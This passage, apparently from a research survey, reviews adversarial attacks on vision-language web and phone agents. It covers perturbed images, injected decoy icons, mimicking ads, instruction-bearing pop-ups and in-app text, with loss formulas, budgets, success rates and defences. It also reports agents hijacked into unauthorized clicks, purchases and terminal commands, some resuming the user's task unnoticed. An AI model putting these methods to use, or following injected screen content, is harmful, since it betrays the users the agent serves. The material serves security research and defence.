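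The experiments used copies of a shop, a forum and a classified-ads site in VisualWebArena, an environment for web agents. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16/256 in one picture, which covered less than 5% of the page. In 200 tasks, the attacker tried either to make the agent believe something false about an item, such as its colour or price, or to make it do something the user hadn't asked for, such as adding the item to the cart. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the main model, 92% of the captions included the attacker's message, but the agent reached the attacker's goal in only 31% of tasks. The older GPT-4V did so in 67%. Text planted openly in the item's description succeeded in 40% of tasks with GPT-4o.

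These rates apply to cases where the agent encounters the image. Wu and colleagues started each task on the page with the image and used only tasks that the best agent at the time could solve without an attack.

The attack was much weaker without an open captioner. In that case, Wu and colleagues used CLIP, a family of open models that turn pictures and texts into comparable lists of numbers. They altered the picture so that its features in four CLIP models moved towards the desired description and away from an unwanted one, hoping that this would have a similar effect on GPT-4o. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, 38% of them contained the intended message and 19% of the attacks succeeded. When it received only the screenshot, 10% of the attacks succeeded. A separate experiment suggests that the picture's size and the other text on the page may explain the low rate. The success rate was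 29% when the picture filled a sixteenth of the screenshot and 55% when it filled half. These rates fell to 13% and 38%, respectively, when other text on the page described the original picture correctly.

Wu and colleagues also tested agents that check their own work. In one design, an evaluator reviews what the agent has done and can trigger a second attempt. The captioner attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 31% to 25% when the evaluator saw a clean caption, but rose to 36% when it saw the altered one. In another design, which scores several possible actions before choosing one, the rate was 26% with the clean caption and 38% with the altered one.

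Agents that work from screenshots alone don't have this captioner. But a screen parser that describes icons in words contains a similar component, and may have the same weakness if its weights are public.

### A picture whose position the attacker can't predict

On a shopping or social media site, the same picture appears in different places for different visitors, beside different content. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) designed an attack called Chameleon for this situation in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*. Like Malicious Image Patches, Chameleon is meant to make the agent write one fixed output, in this case a command to open an address chosen by the attacker.

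Their first addition was realistic training pages. They took the code of a live website, had a language model replace its content with placeholders, and then filled the placeholders with random items from a collection of more than 5,000 per site. Each training step used a newly generated page, with the altered picture in a different place. Another model wrote a plausible request for each page, and a random record of up to ten earlier actions served as the agent's history.

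The second addition was a term that uses the model's attention. Each time a VLM writes a token, it gives weights to the tokens it has received so far, and these weights determine how much each of them contributes. Zhang and colleagues minimise

cross-entropy + 0.3 × (average attention outside the picture ÷ average attention inside it).

The first part makes the attacker's output more likely, and the second draws the model's attention to the picture and away from the changing page around it. They used averages per token so that a small picture isn't at a disadvantage for covering fewer tokens.

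Zhang and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 32/255 and tested on 1,200 generated screenshots from each of six shopping, social media and music sites. The output had to match the target exactly.

| Model | No page context in training | Malicious Image Patches, re-run | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.6% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 3.9% | 5.8% | 26.2% |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 5.3% | 6.8% | 32.6% |
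| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.4% | 11.1% | 50.1% |

Chameleon failed more than half the time on three of the four models, even with twice the usual budget and pages built for the purpose. Results also varied by site, from 8.1% for UI-TARS on one music service to 76.6% for LLaVA on another.

The comparison probably exaggerates Chameleon's advantage. The test pages came from the same generator as Chameleon's training pages, although with different pictures and requests. The re-run of Malicious Image Patches used 12 hand-made screenshots per picture, as in the original. However, the only training length Zhang and colleagues mention is 5,000 steps, and the original needed at least 20,000. If they also stopped the re-run at 5,000, it may not have finished training. Still, the re-run's low success rates are consistent with the original experiment, which never moved the patch.

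Most of the gain came from the generated pages. Replacing them with 100 manually collected screenshots cut the average by about 16 points on both OS-Atlas and LLaVA. Removing the attention term lowered it by 4.6 points on OS-Atlas and 7.5 on LLaVA. Zhang and colleagues also let a UI-TARS agent browse an isolated copy of a music site. The agent opened the right playlist when the picture was clean and the attacker's page when it was altered, but this was a single demonstration, so it doesn't establish a success rate.

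### Steering a choice between products

A seller profits if a shopper's agent buys the seller's product. Because the purchase is a legitimate action, a filter has nothing suspicious to detect. Seip and Hein built their attack, PRAC, for this case. The page shows five products side by side, and the attacker controls one photo, which covers 6.7% of the page. The perturbation budget is 8/255, the smallest of the image attacks discussed here.

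An attack on the written answer runs into a difficulty here, because the coordinates of the click depend on where the product appears. PRAC therefore leaves the answer out of the loss and works only on attention. First, Seip and Hein obtain a short passage in the model's own style that recommends the attacker's product. For the words in this passage that depend most on the screenshot, they measure what share of the attention to the screenshot falls on the attacker's photo. The attack then maximises

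the average of log(attention on the photo ÷ attention on the whole screenshot)

over those words and over the parts of the network that look at the image. These parts are called attention heads, and each computes its own set of weights.

The logarithm makes the attack concentrate on heads that still give the photo little attention. Suppose one head gives the photo 90% of its attention and another gives it 1%. Raising the first to 91% adds about 0.01 to the sum of the logarithms, while raising the second to 2% adds about 0.69. Both changes would raise a plain average by the same amount.

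Training starts with 500 steps at a single position. Because the photo's eventual place in the row is unknown, each of the next 2,500 steps averages the gradients over all five positions. One of the four competing products changes every 50 steps. At the end, Seip and Hein test several versions of the photo against products they didn't use in training and keep the one the model chooses most often. A real seller could do the same on a private copy of the model.

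The researchers altered 40 fashion photos and tested each against new competitors in every position, with five system prompts and four open models. Without an attack, the models chose the product in 20.7% of runs, close to the one in five expected by chance. With PRAC, they chose it in 83.7%. Depending on the prompt, the rate under attack was 97% to 99% for Kimi-VL, 81% to 94% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 78% to 83% for GLM-4.6V-Flash and 64% to 75% for EvoCUA-8B.

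Writing "Choose this product" visibly across the photo raised the average only to 35.5%. A cross-entropy attack on the recommendation, which Seip and Hein also trained over all five positions, reached 61.1%. Without training over positions, its success rate fell by about 80%, which fits the other evidence that an image made for one position doesn't work in another.

Seip and Hein also re-ran Chameleon, which reached only 31.1%. They think changing the position and all the competitors at every step gives the optimisation no steady direction. But they also used a quarter of Chameleon's original budget, fewer steps and a simpler substitute for its generated pages, so the result is weak evidence about the original attack. The two attacks also have different goals. Attention can make a model favour a picture, but it can't specify a command, so Chameleon still needs cross-entropy.

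PRAC's task is fairly easy for an attacker in one respect, because all five products fit the request and the page shows no prices, so the model has little reason to prefer any of them. On a second site, modelled on Airbnb, the agent chose between eight listings with prices, ratings and room types. The average success rate was 50.5%, compared with 11.2% without an attack. Qwen3-VL still chose the attacker's listing in 89.4% of runs, but GLM-4.6V chose it in 25.5%. Other information on the page seems to protect some models much more than others, though the pictures were also smaller and had more possible positions.

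In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) set the attacker a harder task, using a similar five-product page and the same Qwen3-VL model. The attacker had to make the agent choose a product that was wrong for the request. One such attack succeeded on 37 of 60 pages with a visible perturbation budget of 64/255, eight times PRAC's. The attacks differ in other ways, including that Lin and colleagues built theirs to survive compression, whereas compression considerably weakens PRAC. Even so, the result suggests that influencing a choice between equally good products takes a much smaller perturbation than making the agent pick a bad one.

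### Making the altered picture look natural

A pixel budget keeps changes to an image small, but the result can still look speckled. In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) let the image change more freely while trying to keep it looking like an ordinary advertisement. The attacker controls a region of about 300 × 300 pixels, such as an ad slot or a merchant's part of the page.

The attack uses a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it in small steps. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the original advertisement, then uses the model to remove it. At each step, it also adjusts the picture to make the agent more likely to write the attacker's chosen next action. The model tends to keep the picture plausible, while the adjustments change its details. An extra term pushes the process away from its usual smooth path, which helps it avoid getting stuck. Finally,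 the attack adds ordinary pixel noise of up to 16/255 to the darkest 30% of the region, where people are less likely to notice it. This limit applies only to the added pixel noise, not to the changes made with the diffusion model.

Dai and colleagues tested this on 163 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites. They used SeeAct, an agent that describes its next action in words and then matches the description to an element on the page. A typical goal was to make the agent click a button in the advertisement.

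| Model in SeeAct | Chosen action described | Chosen action also matched to its element |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.7% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 95.0% | 70.2% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.1% | 95.6% |

In the first column, a description close in meaning to the target counts as a success, while in the second, only the exact action and element count. The difference is large for Llama, where about a quarter of the apparent successes would not have led to the intended click.

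MIRAGE also outperformed Dai and colleagues' reproduction of WebInject, which could change the whole page but reached only 79.1% on LLaVA and 34.4% on Llama. Without the diffusion model, MIRAGE's rate on LLaVA fell to 73.6%. More flexible changes may therefore matter more than a larger area to change, although the original WebInject might have performed better than the reproduction. Each MIRAGE picture took about an hour to compute.

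The evidence that people overlook these pictures is weaker. Thirty participants each saw ten pairs of screenshots, one altered by MIRAGE and the other by a competing attack, and chose the one that looked malicious. They picked MIRAGE in 22 of 300 comparisons. The paper's text gives 8, but that is the count against pop-ups alone. The competing attacks included visible instructions and pop-ups, so the result shows only that MIRAGE looks less suspicious than those attacks. A comparison with unaltered pages would directly test whether people take it for a normal advertisement.

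### Comparing the success rates

MIRAGE has some of the highest success rates in this group, but its attacker also faced the fewest unknowns. In the main experiments, Dai and colleagues computed each picture for the same screenshot, request and history they tested it on. The closest comparison is therefore the single-pair version of Malicious Image Patches, which succeeded every time on the screenshot it was made for and never on another. MIRAGE might generalise better, but the reported rates don't show that it does.

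| Attack | Picture and budget | What the loss rewards | What changed between making and testing | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner attack | Item or post image, under 5% of the page; 16/256 | A chosen caption | Request and page, neither of which the captioner sees | 31% (GPT-4o), 67% (GPT-4V) |
| Malicious Image Patches | Wallpaper or post, 12–14% of the screen; 25/255 | A complete chosen output | Request and surroundings | 100% with greedy decoding |
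| Chameleon | Uploaded image; 32/255 | A chosen output, plus attention | Request, surroundings and position | 16.6–50.1% |
| PRAC | Product photo, 6.7% of the page; 8/255 | Attention alone | Competing products, position and system prompt | 83.7%, against 20.7% without an attack |
| MIRAGE | Ad region of about 300 × 300 pixels; redrawn, plus 16/255 in dark areas | A chosen next action | Nothing | 70.2–97.2% after matching to an element |

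The last column also mixes different kinds of success. PRAC's rate is about one in five even without an attack, while an agent would almost never write the exact outputs used for Malicious Image Patches or Chameleon by accident. MIRAGE is somewhere in between because an agent might click a button in an advertisement without any attack, though Dai and colleagues' main results don't include a rate for the unaltered page.

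A tester can separate these effects by keeping the same perturbed image and changing one thing at a time: first the request, then the content around the image, then the image's position by a few pixels, and finally its slot on the page. The clean original serves as a control. Even a shift of a few pixels matters because it changes how the visual encoder divides the image.

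## Adding ordinary-looking elements to the screen

An attacker can add a visible decoy, such as an icon, an advertisement or a pop-up, see where the model clicks, and try something else if the click hasn't moved. This doesn't require the model's weights or the optimisation, sometimes tens of thousands of steps, needed to compute an adversarial picture.

### Choosing icons by trial and error

Yang and colleagues automated this process and named it Semantic-level UI Element Injection. "Semantic-level" means that the added element makes sense as part of an interface, unlike noise. The attack links three programs: an editor, which is a VLM that suggests changes; an overlapper, which carries them out; and the victim, the model under attack. Each round has four steps:

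1. The editor receives the screenshot, the instruction and the position of the correct element. It writes three separate proposals, each with up to three new elements, and gives a short description and a rectangle for every element.
2. The overlapper turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It finds the icon with the most similar embedding in a large pool cut from real phone, web and desktop screens, resizes it and pastes it in.
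3. The victim receives each altered screenshot with the original instruction and returns a click.
4. If a click misses the correct element, the attack has succeeded. If all three hit it, the program keeps the screenshot on which the click landed furthest from the element's centre, and the next round adds more icons to that one.

Suppose the instruction is to open the settings and the target is a gear icon. The editor might propose adding a wrench icon slightly further along the same toolbar. If the victim still clicks the gear, but nearer its edge, the wrench stays and the editor adds something else. After five rounds, the screen can have up to 15 extra icons.

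The overlapper uses two thresholds to enforce the rules against covering or copying the target. It discards an icon if its overlap with the target is at least 10% of their combined area, or if their embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.60, where 1 is the maximum. The overlap rule would still allow an icon of 80 × 80 pixels to completely hide a target of 24 × 24, because the overlap would be only 9% of the combined area. This may never have happened, since the editor receives suggested positions beside the target, but a replication should limit the share of the target that an icon covers.

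The similarity rule sets only an upper limit, but icons that look too different from the target don't work either. In about 20 pilot cases, the added icons had an average similarity of 0.22 to the target, and the victim's click hardly moved. The editor can't see what the icon pool contains, so Yang and colleagues gave it six general strategies and examples of descriptions that had worked. One strategy spreads lookalikes along a toolbar, and another highlights the wrong tab as if it were selected.

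### Misses, decoy clicks and repeated attempts

The main test used 885 screenshots and 19 victims, with up to 15 attempts on each task. The table shows three of the victims, with icons developed on UI-TARS-1.5-7B. (Icons developed on GUI-Owl-7B gave similar rates.)

| Result | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | GUI-Owl-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed on the first attempt | – | 6.2% | 10.9% |
| Missed within 3 attempts | 7.0% | 13.0% | 23.9% |
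| Missed within 15 attempts | 22.2% | 33.0% | 51.7% |
| Clicked an added icon within 15 attempts | 15.3% | 23.7% | 23.3% |
| Missed with 3 random icons | 1.3% | 2.4% | 8.5% |
| Missed with 15 random icons | 3.2% | 7.6% | 23.4% |

The rates for 15 attempts are cumulative, and a single altered screen succeeds far less often. On the first attempt, the attack succeeded on about one task in 16 for UI-TARS and one in nine for GUI-Owl. Yang and colleagues don't give a first-attempt rate for Claude, but the average rate over the first three attempts must be between 2.3% and 7.0%.

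The first attempt adds at most three icons, so the closest control is the row with three random icons. For UI-TARS, the chosen icons succeeded more than twice as often as the random ones, but for GUI-Owl the rates were 10.9% for chosen icons and 8.5% for random ones. This comparison is rough because the three random icons may have been spread over more than one attempt. Still, much of the attack's advantage on GUI-Owl seems to come from the later rounds, when the program can build on what has already moved the click.

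An attacker who only wants the agent to fail needs it to miss the correct element, but one who wants it to open a particular page needs it to click the added icon. For Claude and UI-TARS, the number of tasks in which the model clicked an added icon was about 70% of the number in which it missed the correct element. For GUI-Owl it was only 45%, so many of its errors landed elsewhere on the screen. UI-TARS's median first miss was about 210 pixels from the centre of the correct element, so most of its errors weren't near misses.

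To test whether the decoys kept attracting the model, Yang and colleagues continued the search after the first miss. In the remaining attempts, UI-TARS missed again 58.2% of the time and clicked an added icon 22.7% of the time. With random icons, it missed again 57.9% of the time but clicked an added icon in only 0.8% of attempts. The similar miss rates suggest that some tasks are fragile, and that a model that fails one of them once will often fail it again for any reason. The decoy clicks are better evidence that the chosen icons themselves attract the model. However, the later attempts aren't independent repetitions, as the paper describes them, because later rounds start from a screen that has already misled the model. Showing the model the same screen many times would test for a lasting effect more directly.

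The choice of editor also affects the result. Replacing Qwen3-VL-Plus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the miss rate from 33.0% to 42.4% on UI-TARS and from 22.2% to 26.9% on Claude itself. Yang and colleagues take the second increase as a sign that a model is good at finding its own blind spots. But the miss rate rose by 5 to 9 points on the other two victim models and by just under 5 on Claude, so a simpler explanation is that Claude is a better editor. Stronger editors are likely to produce higher miss rates than those published.

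Larger models were usually somewhat harder to mislead. Qwen3-VL's miss rate fell from 38.5% at 2 billion parameters to 25.5% at 32 billion. The largest version also did better than the smallest in four of the five families of specialised GUI models tested at more than one size. In the fifth, OpenCUA, the miss rate rose from 51.6% to 56.5%.

The results may not fully apply to deployed agents, because Yang and colleagues switched off Claude's reasoning and asked it only for coordinates, whereas a deployed agent may reason before it clicks. They also call the icons indistinguishable from real interface components but report no test with people. Although the icons are real, a toolbar with a dozen extra ones might confuse a person too.

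### Advertisements that imitate the page

An advertiser can make an advertisement that looks like part of the page, even though they can't put icons in someone else's toolbar. Fake download buttons have fooled people this way for years. In *Magnetic Ads*, a poster for a University of Washington course, Navot placed advertisements that imitated page elements into screenshots of a shopping deals website. The attacker controlled only the advertisement. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Molmo, an open VLM from the Allen Institute for AI, all wrongly located the requested element inside the advertisement. Each example took at most five queries to find and then worked in all three trials.

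Because these examples were selected, they show that such advertisements exist and are easy to find, but not how often they work. The poster's main experiment is less like an attack on a GUI agent. Its attack hides faint changes in a normal advertisement, needs gradients, and fools a small object detector that Navot had trained on 50 screenshots.

*SusBench* (2025) compared people with agents on dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices they didn't intend. Two agents that worked from screenshots alone, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, avoided one type, disguised advertisements, much more often than agents built on Browser Use, a tool that draws boxes around the page's elements. The gap was almost 40 percentage points for two of the Browser Use agents. The Browser Use agents did better on pop-up advertisements. In 19 cases, at least one person or agent failed to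 avoid a pop-up, and in 16 of those, only people, screenshot agents or both failed. Many of these pop-ups had a hard-to-see close button that Browser Use had drawn a box around.

### Pop-ups that tell the agent where to click

*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2025) tested pop-ups that combine a decoy with an instruction, using 50 easy tasks from OSWorld, which are set on a working desktop, and 72 from VisualWebArena. The default pop-up had a short phrase summarising the user's request, an instruction to click at stated coordinates or on a numbered label, and an "OK" banner. For set-of-marks agents, the attack also added a matching text description to the accessibility tree.

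On average, the attacked agents clicked the pop-ups in 92.7% of steps in OSWorld and 73.1% of steps in VisualWebArena. When an agent clicked a pop-up, the test software ignored the click and the task continued, so a single task could count as several successful attacks. At low rates, counting steps understates how many tasks are affected. In one run with a protective prompt, the agent clicked pop-ups in 5.9% of steps but at least once in 32% of tasks.

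Zhang and colleagues then changed one part of the pop-up at a time, testing agents that ran on GPT-4-Turbo in OSWorld and GPT-4o in VisualWebArena. The table shows the share of steps in which the agent clicked the pop-up.

| Pop-up | OSWorld, screenshot only | OSWorld, set-of-marks | VisualWebArena, set-of-marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Half the size | 87.4% | 90.1% | 60.0% |
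| No text | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| A guess at the user's request | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
| A fake virus warning | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| "Click here", without a location | 11.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% |
| "Advertisement" in place of "OK" | 66.5% | 77.9% | 56.7% |

An empty box drew almost no clicks, so nearly all of the effect comes from the text. Halving the size hardly mattered. In the default setup, the attacker also knows what the user asked for. When a language model guessed the request from the screen instead, the rate fell by about 40% for the screenshot agent and by almost 90% on VisualWebArena.

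The screenshot agent's result for "click here" is the most relevant to grounding. Without printed coordinates, the rate fell from 93.3% to 11.3%, because the agent had mostly been copying numbers from the pop-up rather than finding it on the screen. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's difficulty in locating the pop-up on its own. If they are right, a newer model that locates elements well might follow the plain wording more often, so better grounding would make this attack easier.

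The high rates also come from models released in 2024. *EVA* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the attack on newer models, using the version in which the attacker guesses the user's request. The agents clicked the attacker's button in 26.8% of cases with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 42.4% with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, 45.3% with GUI-Owl-7B and 58.9% with Qwen3-VL-8B. The tasks and the way of counting differ from those in the original study, so these figures don't show whether models have improved, but pop-ups still worked on all four.

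Some later tests use more realistic pop-ups and a stricter measure of success. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes pop-ups that a language model writes to fit the current screen and the agent's last few steps. Both buttons close the pop-up, but the attack succeeds only if the agent presses the one that accepts the misleading content, so an agent can dismiss the pop-up without being counted as misled. Sun, Zhu and colleagues saw UI-TARS-1.5-7B click on harmless pop-ups even when nothing covered the button it needed.

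### Posts and listings in phone apps

On a phone, outsiders usually can't open a pop-up over someone else's app, but they can write a post, a review or a product description that appears in it. *Hijacking JARVIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces AgentHazard, a test built around this kind of access. Its software runs on an Android device, recognises chosen parts of an app's screen and draws new text over them in the app's style. It also changes the accessibility information to match, so agents that read text instead of screenshots receive the same content.

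Liu and colleagues tested seven agents on 58 tasks in eight apps, with three kinds of text. The simplest was a bare instruction such as "click here". The next added a purpose related to the task, and the most elaborate was a message that people had written to fit the task or resemble a system notice. The text succeeded in 9.8%, 24.8% and 28.8% of cases respectively. These averages combine three goals: making the agent click, leave the app or declare the task finished. For clicks alone, the rates were 7.6%, 27.2% and 34.9%.

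Most of the increase came from adding a purpose, which a program can do automatically. Writing each message by hand added comparatively little. Repeating a message didn't help. In a test of 18 tasks, one misleading element produced the unwanted click in 7 tasks (38.9%), and five copies produced it in 6 (33.3%).

A separate set of 840 one-step tasks, built from screenshots of commercial apps, lets us compare agents that see the screen with agents that get only a text description of it.

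| Model | Text only | Screenshot only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 42.3% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.3% | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.3% | 21.8% | 23.2% |

Each model followed misleading content more often when it was given a screenshot. Liu and colleagues suggest that models accept content in an image more readily than content in a structured list, though they didn't test that explanation. Leaving out screenshots would have a drawback, because all three models were more accurate on clean screens with them.

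Text that blends into an app is harder to detect than a pop-up. A detector based on GPT-4o-mini flagged 98.3% of screens with pop-ups, 37.9% of those with altered native text and 10.3% of unaltered screens. Its detection rate for native text was therefore about 28 points above its false alarm rate.

A later version, *Mobile GUI Agents under Real-world Threats* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), has 122 tasks in its live environment, draws on 33 commercial apps and reports an average misleading rate of 42.0%. Because the test also changed, the rise from 28.8% doesn't mean that agents have become easier to mislead.

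### Appearance or wording

The blank pop-ups show that a box needs words to attract clicks. To test whether a better-looking box would attract more clicks, Lu and colleagues kept the wording fixed and made 18 versions of the box, using three sizes (from 300 × 150 to 720 × 300 pixels), three horizontal positions, and black or red text. Each version appeared in 100 tasks on copies of Amazon, Gmail, Discord and YouTube.

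Across versions that differed in size, position and text colour, the success rate stayed between 13.3% and 19.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and between 28.3% and 40.0% for GPT-4V. With 100 tasks per version, each rate has a standard error of roughly four or five percentage points. Chance alone could produce ranges this wide, so these differences may have had no effect.

EVA keeps the pop-up's box fixed and changes its text. If the agent closes the pop-up, a language model rewrites the text to seem more trustworthy. If the agent ignores it, the rewrite makes the text more urgent. On average, each success took fewer than two rewrites. EVA condenses the successful texts into general rules, and in the final test a model uses those rules to write new pop-ups without access to the user's request.

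| Wording of the pop-up | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 16.2% | 23.6% |
| Written by a model from the screen alone | 38.8% | 44.4% |
| Written with EVA's rules | 68.4% | 61.4% |

Rewording added 52 points for one model and 38 for the other, while changing the box moved the results by at most 6 and 12 points. Having a model write text that suited the screen, before any rules were added, accounted for a little under half of the gain for Qwen2.5-VL and slightly more than half for GPT-4V. The rules didn't always help. On the copy of Gmail, they lowered GPT-4V's rate to 18.5%, below the 26.4% for the original text.

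Lu and colleagues conclude that wording, not appearance, is the main cause of success. This is well supported for plain pop-ups, but the comparison was uneven. EVA searched for better wording, using each failure to guide the next attempt. For appearance, they tested only 18 fixed versions of the box, all white and opaque, and did not search for a more effective design.

Appearance matters when an agent is choosing between similar items. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) restyled the first item on pages from two shops, two travel sites and a news site, without changing its text. They ran each of 48 versions 50 times with four models. Coloured backgrounds raised the item's share of clicks by an average of 11.7 percentage points, and larger cards also attracted more clicks. Moving the item to a sidebar cut its share from 25.6% to 6.0% for UI-TARS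 and from 36.4% to 5.5% for OpenAI's computer-use agent. Blurring the item's photo made little difference, but blurring the whole card, including its text, clearly reduced clicks.

Yu and colleagues found no consistent effect from fonts or text colour across models, though individual models can be sensitive to them. The five versions that UI-TARS clicked most all changed the font or its size, and the most effective one raised the model's click rate from 25.6% to 40.9%.

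The two results are compatible because the agent faces a different decision in each. It needs a reason to click a pop-up that has nothing to do with its task, and only the pop-up's words can give it one. On a page of laptops, every item is already a plausible answer, so colour, size and position can affect which one the agent picks. The added icons in Semantic-level UI Element Injection are closer to the laptops, since they carry no instructions and work by looking like a possible target. A test of advertisements would need to vary the wording as well as the colour, size and position, because an advertisement can be a plausible target and also give the agent a reason to click.

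## Following an error through to an executed action

After a model writes the attacker's answer, the agent's software still has to find a command in it, work out which element the command refers to, and carry it out. The attack can fail at any of these steps, but some published success rates are based only on the model's answer. Chameleon's rate, for example, is the share of answers that match the attacker's text exactly.

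### From the answer to a changed page

A web agent's model usually writes some reasoning along with the action it recommends. The software searches this text for fixed patterns, extracts a command such as "click, element 21" and discards the rest. If the model writes the action in the wrong format, the software finds no command to run. Requiring an exact text match can make an attack look weaker than it is. Zhang and colleagues count a stray space or an added "www" in Chameleon's target address as a failure, although a browser might open the page anyway.

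If the agent works with numbered elements, the software then looks up element 21. The attack fails at this step if that number belongs to something else on the current page or to nothing.

The form of the answer also affects what the model relies on. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a correct screenshot and a list of elements in which the researchers had swapped the target's text with another element's. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the faulty list in 11% of cases when it answered with coordinates, 64% with an element's identifier, 90% with its position in the list and 98% with its text label. However, answering with coordinates also produced the most errors (43%) when the list was correct. The test did not alter the screenshots, but it shows why a result for a model that writes coordinates may not hold for an agent that runs the same model and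 asks for element numbers.

Before acting, the agent can crop the chosen element from the screenshot and ask the model whether it shows what the user wanted. When Zhang and colleagues added this check on a set of small web tasks, clicks that followed the swapped text fell from 93–98% to 22–38%. The agents mostly refused to act instead, so they still got almost none of these steps right. The check may also be weaker against an adversarial picture, because the crop contains the perturbation too.

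Several seconds can pass between the screenshot and the click. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) proposes taking a fresh screenshot just before each action and aborting if the screen has changed suspiciously. This should catch a window that appears at the last moment, but it won't catch an altered product photo, because the photo looks the same in both screenshots.

A wrong click may have little effect. Zhang and colleagues checked 36 misdirected taps in Android apps and found that 25 of them opened a wrong page. They also tested whether agents could recover from an early mistake in browser tasks of up to six clicks, swapping the text only at the first step and leaving every later screen correct. Agents recovered in 41% to 63% of episodes when the task normally took one click, but in at most 3% when it took two or more.

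The final test of an attack is whether it changes something the user didn't ask to change. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine simulated websites that could be reset after each run. A program reads the site's stored data and checks whether the attacker's change took place, whether it was still there when the agent stopped, and whether the agent did the user's task. Across eight models, agents clicked injected pop-ups in 52.4% of runs, but the attacker's change was in place at the end in only 17.1%. The earlier pop-up study could record only the click rate, because clicks on the pop-ups had no effect in its software.

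Two of the newest models in that test hardly ever clicked when the attack was injected into the page. For every kind of injected content, the rate was at most 5.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 2.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Their overall attack success rates were higher, at 9.7% and 15.2%, because those totals include attacks that add text to the user's own instruction, which succeeded about a third of the time on each model. The totals therefore overstate what a web page alone can do to these agents.

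Huang and colleagues don't count an attack as a success if the agent undoes the resulting change before it stops. That is reasonable for a changed setting, but less so for a sent message, which somebody may already have read.

Agents that review their own work face a similar problem, because the review comes after the action. Wu and colleagues gave their evaluator a clean caption. Attacks succeeded in 31 of every 100 first attempts, and the evaluator rejected 13 of those 31, but second attempts with the same altered picture added 7 new successes. In a real shop, an order placed during a rejected first attempt might already have gone through.

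### AgentHijack: three measures for one attack

Liu and colleagues designed AgentHijack, published in September 2026, to show at which step an attack fails. An altered picture on a web page is meant to make the agent open a terminal and run a command that the user didn't ask for. The commands change files, settings or services on a test machine. The researchers combined 15 attack goals with two web pages and four ordinary user tasks to make 120 cases. They ran each case once on each of five open backends (the models behind the agent), for 600 runs in total.

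They judge each case in three ways:

- **Text:** the model's output contains the whole of the attacker's target text.
- **Action:** the agent's software accepts the output as the intended action, which means opening a terminal and entering the command.
- **Environment:** a check of the machine at the end finds the unauthorized change.

| Backend | Target text | Accepted as an action | Environment changed |
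|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B is the most vulnerable of the five when measured by the text it produces, and the safest when measured by changes to the machine. The attack produced the target text in all 120 cases, and the software accepted 30 of them as the intended action, but none changed the machine. Judging the attack by only the first or last of these results would make it look like either a complete success or a complete failure.

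UI-TARS carried out the attack in none of the 120 cases, but it may have failed for the same reasons that it fails at ordinary work. Liu and colleagues describe it as clicking in the wrong place, repeating actions and drifting off the task. They don't publish completion rates for the ordinary tasks, which would help to settle this. If that is why it failed, a more capable agent built on a similar model could do real harm when shown the same picture. And with each case run only once, zero successes in 120 is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

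The other backends failed in different ways. Aguvis often wrote explanations or broken fragments instead of a usable command. EvoCUA tended to keep inspecting the page without acting. The two Qwen models sometimes went back to the user's task. Other attempts produced an accepted command but failed because the wrong window was active, the steps ran in the wrong order or the machine didn't allow the change.

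The overall rate of 20.3% depends heavily on one model, Qwen3.5-4B, which accounts for 67 of the 122 cases in which the machine changed. The other four backends together have a rate of 11.5%. Adding another weak agent would lower the average even if the attack stayed the same.

The paper is also somewhat unclear about what the first drop measures. One part describes the text measure as an online result, taken from the agent's run on the live page. Another calls it offline, and the discussion of failures mentions cases that matched the target text in offline validation but produced only a stray click online. If some of the 84.5% comes from saved screenshots, the fall to 47.0% includes both answers that the software couldn't use and pictures that stopped working once a browser displayed them. A tester who repeats the experiment should take all three measures from the same run.

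The choice of user tasks probably helped the attacker. All four required the agent to open a terminal and write something harmless, so the task already included the first half of the action the attacker wanted. An agent asked to compare two products would have no reason to open a terminal, so a check for unexpected programs would be more likely to detect the attack.

In some successful cases, the agent ran the attacker's command and then returned to the user's task. The user would see the work continue normally, so a completed task is poor evidence that nothing else happened. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, safeguards at each point, such as comparing the output with the user's request, requiring approval before a terminal command runs, restricting what the agent's account may change, and keeping screenshots and logs for later review.

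### WebMirage: hitting an element whose number changes

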